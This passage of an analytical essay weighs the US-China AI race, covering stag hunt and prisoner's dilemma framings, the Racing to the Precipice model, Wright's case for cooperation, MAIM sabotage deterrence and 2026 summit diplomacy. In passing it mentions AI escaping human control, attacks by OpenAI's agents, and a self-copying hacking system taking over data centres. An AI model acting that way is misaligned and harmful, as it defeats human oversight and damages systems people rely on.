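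Critics of Amodei also question whether a lead in AI would result in domination. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to others. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a country that represses its own people will try to conquer others. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's worry about what a government could do with overwhelming power, although that worry applies to any government.

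Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or engineers, and drones still need minerals, energy and supply chains. He points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control. But the greater that risk, the less a country gains by racing while the other holds back, and the more the game resembles a stag hunt.

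Bauschard also worries that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act, and move while it still could, for example against Taiwan. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large lead to give the best prospects for talks on safety. A modest lead might well make Beijing more willing to talk and a crushing one make it more willing to fight, but nobody has shown how large a lead would have to be before the risk of conflict outweighed the better prospects for talks.

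### The stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the two countries are already in a stag hunt. They compare the usual picture of a race to the game of chicken in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. The first table above would become a game of chicken if each country got less when both raced (say 0) than when it paced alone. Each country would then want to do the opposite of what it expected the other to do.

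Babic and Wong reject this picture because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. For example, anyone can download and run the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In their account, the "stag" that the countries can catch only together consists of commercial benefits and avoided disasters, such as a conflict that escalates because each side overestimates the threat from the other.

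But even if the race isn't a game of chicken, it could still be a prisoner's dilemma, because only one country can have the stronger army, even though any number of people can use the same model. The race is a stag hunt only if a country does worse by racing alone than by cooperating, which Babic and Wong assume more than they demonstrate. The shared dangers they list are the right kind of evidence, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents later in the year strengthened their case, because a swarm that took over the internet would cross borders. We can still only guess how much such dangers reduce the value of racing alone.

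China's official language fits the stag hunt well. Its diplomats often speak of "win-win cooperation". On 19 May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two AI powers should work together to develop and govern AI for the common good, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The same article reports that five weeks later China put ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies, on an export-control list and barred 46 American firms from government contracts.

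The second statement doesn't prove that the first was propaganda, because China was retaliating for the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. Players who want to cooperate also punish defection, as in Axelrod's repeated games, so the sanctions don't show whether Beijing wants joint gains or an advantage. But they do show that its kind words aren't a reason to expect restraint if Washington presses it.

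### Is there a finish line?

Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. Anthropic wants the US to stay ahead but says the word wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over how capable each country's AI is, how widely the country uses and exports it, and how well its politics survive the upheaval. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. The Lowy Institute published an argument that AI may become superintelligent but that Chinese companies will probably get there soon after American ones, much as the US could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

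Whether the race has a finish line determines whether the game is played once or many times. If neither side can win for good, each has to live with the other's response next year, and repeated exchanges can help build trust, as they do between the potter and the weaver. If AI that improves itself gives the first country to build it a permanent lead, there is no next round in which to punish a cheat. Amodei's argument therefore depends most on his claim about a runaway advantage. The speed-up in AI research makes that claim more plausible than it was a few years ago, but it doesn't show how quickly others could copy the leader.

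Talk of a race may also help create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese domination in an essay against AI safety regulation. Both had business interests in the outcome, as does Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies. Those interests are a reason to check their arguments, but don't refute them.

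Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first. In the stag hunt, the language could do harm without changing what either country would gain, simply by leading each to believe that the other is less than two-thirds likely to hold back. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepted that the competition is real but also warned that a strategy based on the idea of a finish line could do more harm than the threat it addresses.

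There is some experimental evidence that framing affects public opinion. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the US should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Support for cooperation clearly exceeded support for investment only among those who had read about the risks. The study measured answers given right after a short text, years before AI became a major political issue, and it can't show how officials react to the same messages.

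### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race with a finish line, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1.

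Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so its expected payoff from winning is at most *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Accepting defeat is at least as good when *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster is 30 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises it to 60 per cent.

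The model therefore supports Anthropic's claim that a close race is more dangerous, and it also shows that reducing hostility can lower the danger, as lengthening the lead does. Adding teams usually raises the risk and, more surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about capability. With two bitter rivals whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows either capability. It averages two-thirds if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that find themselves almost level abandon nearly all their precautions. The model doesn't test what would happen if rivals could check each other's safety work, which the proposals for pacing require.

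The teams also choose only once and can't make agreements, and the winner takes the whole prize. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues relaxed the first of these assumptions in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), where developers race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing well. They found that the outcome depends on how soon someone can win. If victory is close, developers who ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation can help. If it is far off, society would do better with more risk-taking under some conditions, and a rule that always enforced caution would then do harm.

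## Wright's case for cooperating with China on AI

In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), an essay that also ran in The Washington Post, Wright asked the United States to reverse its slide into a second cold war and work with China to guide AI. He wanted a shift towards engagement as large as the foreign policy change George Kennan set off in 1947 by arguing for "containing" the Soviet Union. He thought even readers who doubted that AI might wipe out humanity had reason to agree, because AI could destabilise societies within a few years. He has held this position since and defends it at length in *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning*, published in June 2026.

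### Dangers that cross borders

Wright starts from dangers that no country can keep out. In an early 2026 essay for his NonZero Newsletter, he argues that even if no American company made an AI that could help someone build a bioweapon, a contagious germ designed with a foreign AI would probably still reach Americans. A podcast interview, Rozenshtein and Wright's *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (2026), adds the example of a hacking system that copies itself from one data centre to the next, growing stronger as it takes over more computers.

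If national laws can't keep such things out, a country also needs to know that nobody abroad is building them. Wright therefore wants agreements that limit certain kinds of AI and let each side check the other's compliance, starting with the United States and China because they are the two leading AI powers. He expects checking to be harder than it was with nuclear weapons, so he wants to supplement it with "organic transparency", the knowledge of another country that comes from close economic, scientific and cultural contact. He also thinks governments will need more "cognitive empathy", his term for understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily agreeing or sharing their feelings.

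The early steps of this argument are the most convincing. Neither government gains if a terrorist releases a pathogen or a rogue AI takes over data centres, so against these dangers the two countries are much like doubles partners in tennis. But their shared interest is weaker in military competition and spying, which make up much of their rivalry, because better AI on one side threatens the other. A deal between the two governments also wouldn't reach everyone who has already downloaded a powerful model. Wright sees an agreement with China as the first step and expects that other countries will have to join.

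### What is new since *Nonzero*

In *Nonzero*, Wright expected a common danger to bring countries together. AI now poses such a danger, and he writes in the new book that "shared trepidation" can help people cooperate. He also sees another benefit in trade, that it helps people learn what is going on in their suppliers' country. He returns to Teilhard's idea of a global brain as well, with AI systems as some of its neurons.

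The demand for moral change is new to Wright's argument. In *Nonzero*, people could build states without first becoming wiser, and they began treating outsiders better later, once they needed them. The title of *The God Test* refers mainly to the kind of test a god might set, in which people must behave better to be saved. Wright thinks natural selection has inclined us to believe that our own side is right and its rivals are wrong. He calls this the psychology of tribalism and suggests mindfulness meditation as one of several ways to overcome it.

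Wright's example is American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Americans see the controls as self-defence, but he says in *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that many Chinese people see them as an attempt to keep their country down. Each side can then mistake the other's defensive moves for aggression and respond in kind, a cycle that he says contributed to the First World War. In a stag hunt, such mistakes could start a race that neither side wanted. Cognitive empathy won't always be reassuring, since it will also make clear when a rival does want to dominate.

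Wright says there is almost no evidence that Beijing hopes to impose its system of government on other countries. He adds that China hasn't invaded or bombed another country since 1979, whereas the US has done so at least once per president on average. This is a useful corrective to American assumptions, although China's navy did kill more than 60 Vietnamese at a disputed reef in 1988. China's past behaviour also doesn't answer Amodei's worry about overwhelming power. Wright doesn't want China to have such power either, and would prefer a balance in which neither country dominates.

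Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast about China and admires the book, asked in *But China!* whether it is hopeless to rely on moral progress when there is so little time. Wright told Rozenshtein that he hopes people will start to cooperate better partly of their own accord as the challenge unfolds. If so, fear of AI will produce most of the cooperation, as *Nonzero* would predict, and meditation will matter much less.

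### Racing and sabotage

Wright calls the argument that the US can't regulate or slow AI because China would pull ahead "But China". He thinks some people in Silicon Valley use this argument as a convenient way to resist regulation, though he accepts that Amodei sincerely believes the US needs a lead. He objects that a race leaves societies too little time to adapt, and that its last stage could start a war.

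The second objection draws on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Suppose two countries both believe that the first to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will dominate the other, even with a lead of only months. The country behind then has a reason to wreck the leader's project while it still can, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres.

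Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace, because a country that expects sabotage may decide not to seek dominance. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because an attack would probably destroy both sides.

Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, replies that the rules are too ambiguous for this to be stable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China would lose 10 if the US gained lasting dominance, and sabotage would cost China 2 through retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, China gains by attacking once it thinks the chance of American dominance is above 20 per cent. Washington can keep Beijing's estimate below 20 per cent only if it knows what that estimate is. If Washington thinks the estimate is 10 per cent when it is really 30, it will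 carry on and provoke an attack it thought it had avoided.

Nuclear deterrence has had false alarms too, but a missile launch is a much clearer signal than a promising training run. Wright adds that MAIM depends on each government judging well when the other feels threatened, and he thinks the US has a bad record at this. If he is right that MAIM won't keep the peace, the danger of sabotage remains, which is a reason both to doubt the deterrent and to avoid a close race to superintelligence.

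He also argues that the chip controls make war over Taiwan more likely. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips, and a war would probably disable its factories. China has less to lose by invading now that it can get those chips only on a kind of black market. If the US also seemed close to superintelligence, China might even want to disable the factories.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it is. The chips are only one of China's reasons not to invade, alongside the likely casualties, economic sanctions and the risk of fighting the US. The case for the controls is also serious. Training the most powerful AI takes enormous numbers of chips, which only a few factories can make, so chips are far easier to restrict than ideas or software. The controls also don't depend on trust, because they limit what China can build whatever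 its intentions. If they preserve an American lead in computing power, they could give the US more time to be careful. The choice depends on whether that extra time is worth a greater risk of war, and neither side has good estimates of the time gained or the added risk.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Wright for The Cognitive Revolution, described another reason for racing, which he attributed to people at Anthropic. The argument is that making very powerful AI safe may require help from powerful AI, so a company might race now to build a lead, then use that lead for safety work when its AI is about to become smarter than people. Labenz thought this might give the company three to six months in 2028 or 2029, and said he didn't like those odds.

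Wright replied that the plan invites sabotage at the most delicate moment and assumes that the safety work will succeed. He also fears that rapid change could cause enough disorder in the US to let an authoritarian take over from within, which is part of what the race is meant to prevent. He conceded that rapprochement with China is also a long shot, but said that if every plan is this delicate, people should want more time.

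### Could an agreement hold?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, told Wright that even the most extreme hawks would like to cooperate with China if they could. They doubt that any institution can make cooperation safe, much as American strategists in the early Cold War would have been glad to give up nuclear weapons if they had trusted the Soviet Union to do the same. Wright responded mostly by arguing for a less biased view of other countries. That might correct exaggerated fears, but neither government could use it to tell whether the other was cheating, so much of Rozenshtein's objection remains unanswered.

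How reliable the checking must be depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each country gets 3 if both pace, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose a country races in secret and its rival starts racing too if it finds out. The cheater then gets 4 if it stays hidden and 2 if it doesn't, so honesty is better on average if the chance of discovery is above one half. But if a secret lead is worth 10, as it might be if it led to lasting dominance, the chance of discovery has to be above 87.5 per cent. Imperfect checking could therefore support an agreement about modest advantages, but an agreement about superintelligence might need nearly perfect checking.

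Labenz mentioned proposals for chips that report their location and whether they are training an AI or just running one, but these still need serious technical work. Wright accepts that formal checks will be hard, and he expects organic transparency to help. He says Americans were confident during the Cold War that France and Britain weren't plotting against them, partly because so many people travelled and did business between these countries. When scientists and business people from two countries have drinks together, they learn things that inspectors might miss.

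The close contact Wright recommends could raise the chance of discovering a large project, which needs builders, engineers and a great deal of electricity. It would help least in detecting a small team under orders to keep quiet. France and Britain offer limited support for his case because they were already American allies, and trust may have led to close contact as much as contact led to trust. The European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. Close scientific contact would also make it easier to steal research, so a government that feared falling behind might resist it.

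Wright fears, as he did in *Nonzero*, that a bad global authority would have no rival to replace it, so he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible, with every country having a say. He prefers "global governance" to "world government", partly because the second phrase suggests more centralisation. He also points out that the US and China can do a lot between themselves without any global body. These are sensible limits, but he hasn't described an institution that could stop a dangerous project without having dangerous power itself.

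Others accept the need for agreements but don't think they require warmer relations. The US and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while remaining enemies, so Washington and Beijing could make similar deals on AI. Wright agrees that such deals are possible and useful, but he doesn't think a few will be enough as AI advances, because he expects AI to require much more detailed coordination and much more knowledge of what the other country is doing. He may be right, but this is a prediction about future technology, and the Cold War treaties show that governments can start making agreements while they are still hostile to each other.

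Reviewers have doubted both Wright's premise and his solutions. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) found the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions "overly simplistic". Jacob Bacharach, in The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?*, compared belief in a coming superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to bet on God's existence than against it. He recalled Diderot's reply that an imam could say the same. The comparison is a fair warning against reasoning from enormous stakes alone, but Wright's argument about pathogens and hacking doesn't depend on superintelligence. The complaint about simplistic solutions is harder to answer, because Wright says more about why the two countries should trust each other than about how they could.

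### The forecast and the summits of 2026

Early in 2026, Wright placed some hope in Trump, who he thought would make a deal with anyone and cared more about popularity than ideology. He imagined that an AI calamity, alarming but not too deadly, might persuade Trump to support international rules. By July he was more optimistic. In NonZero Newsletter's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he predicted that more China hawks would come to support agreements as they learned more about the risks of AI.

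Wright's main example was Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. The Trump administration had just delayed the release of two powerful American models while it assessed their dangers. Harris saw good reason for caution, because he thought China was certain to find ways around the safeguards on such models once they were public. But he also thought routine delays would slow American companies while China kept developing AI, including cyberweapons. He concluded that the US would need either an enforceable and verifiable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI by means short of open war. He thought verification would be very hard, but still wanted to keep a treaty as an option.

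Harris's argument depends on self-interest, not on friendship or cognitive empathy. This makes it more likely to persuade other hawks, but for the same reason, their support for a treaty wouldn't show that a wider rapprochement had begun.

Wright also pointed to a new dialogue on AI, which he called one of the "undercelebrated fruits" of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirms that Trump and Xi agreed to hold one. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

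Wright praised the dialogue before it had started. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump. The plan revived an earlier effort; according to Fudan University, the two countries' presidents had agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and officials had met in Geneva in May 2024.

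Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the AI talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

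The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products. Xinhua did not mention the round of AI talks due that month. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said on the same day that the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

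The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

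These events support part of Wright's forecast. He had understood the dialogue to be mainly about cybersecurity, and expected its scope to grow if the two governments kept it going. By November they had agreed to share information about AI incidents and, if Bessent is right, had also agreed on a principle for military AI. But neither had promised to slow down, limit what it builds or let the other inspect its work. Their agreements so far look more like the narrow deals of the Cold War than the deep engagement Wright thinks is necessary.

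Wright was still discussing the risk of a US–China arms race in August, in an interview with Michael Shermer, *Are We Building a God?* (2026). The dispute over chips has also continued. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, but reported no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American curbs on AI chips were among the main threats to the détente.
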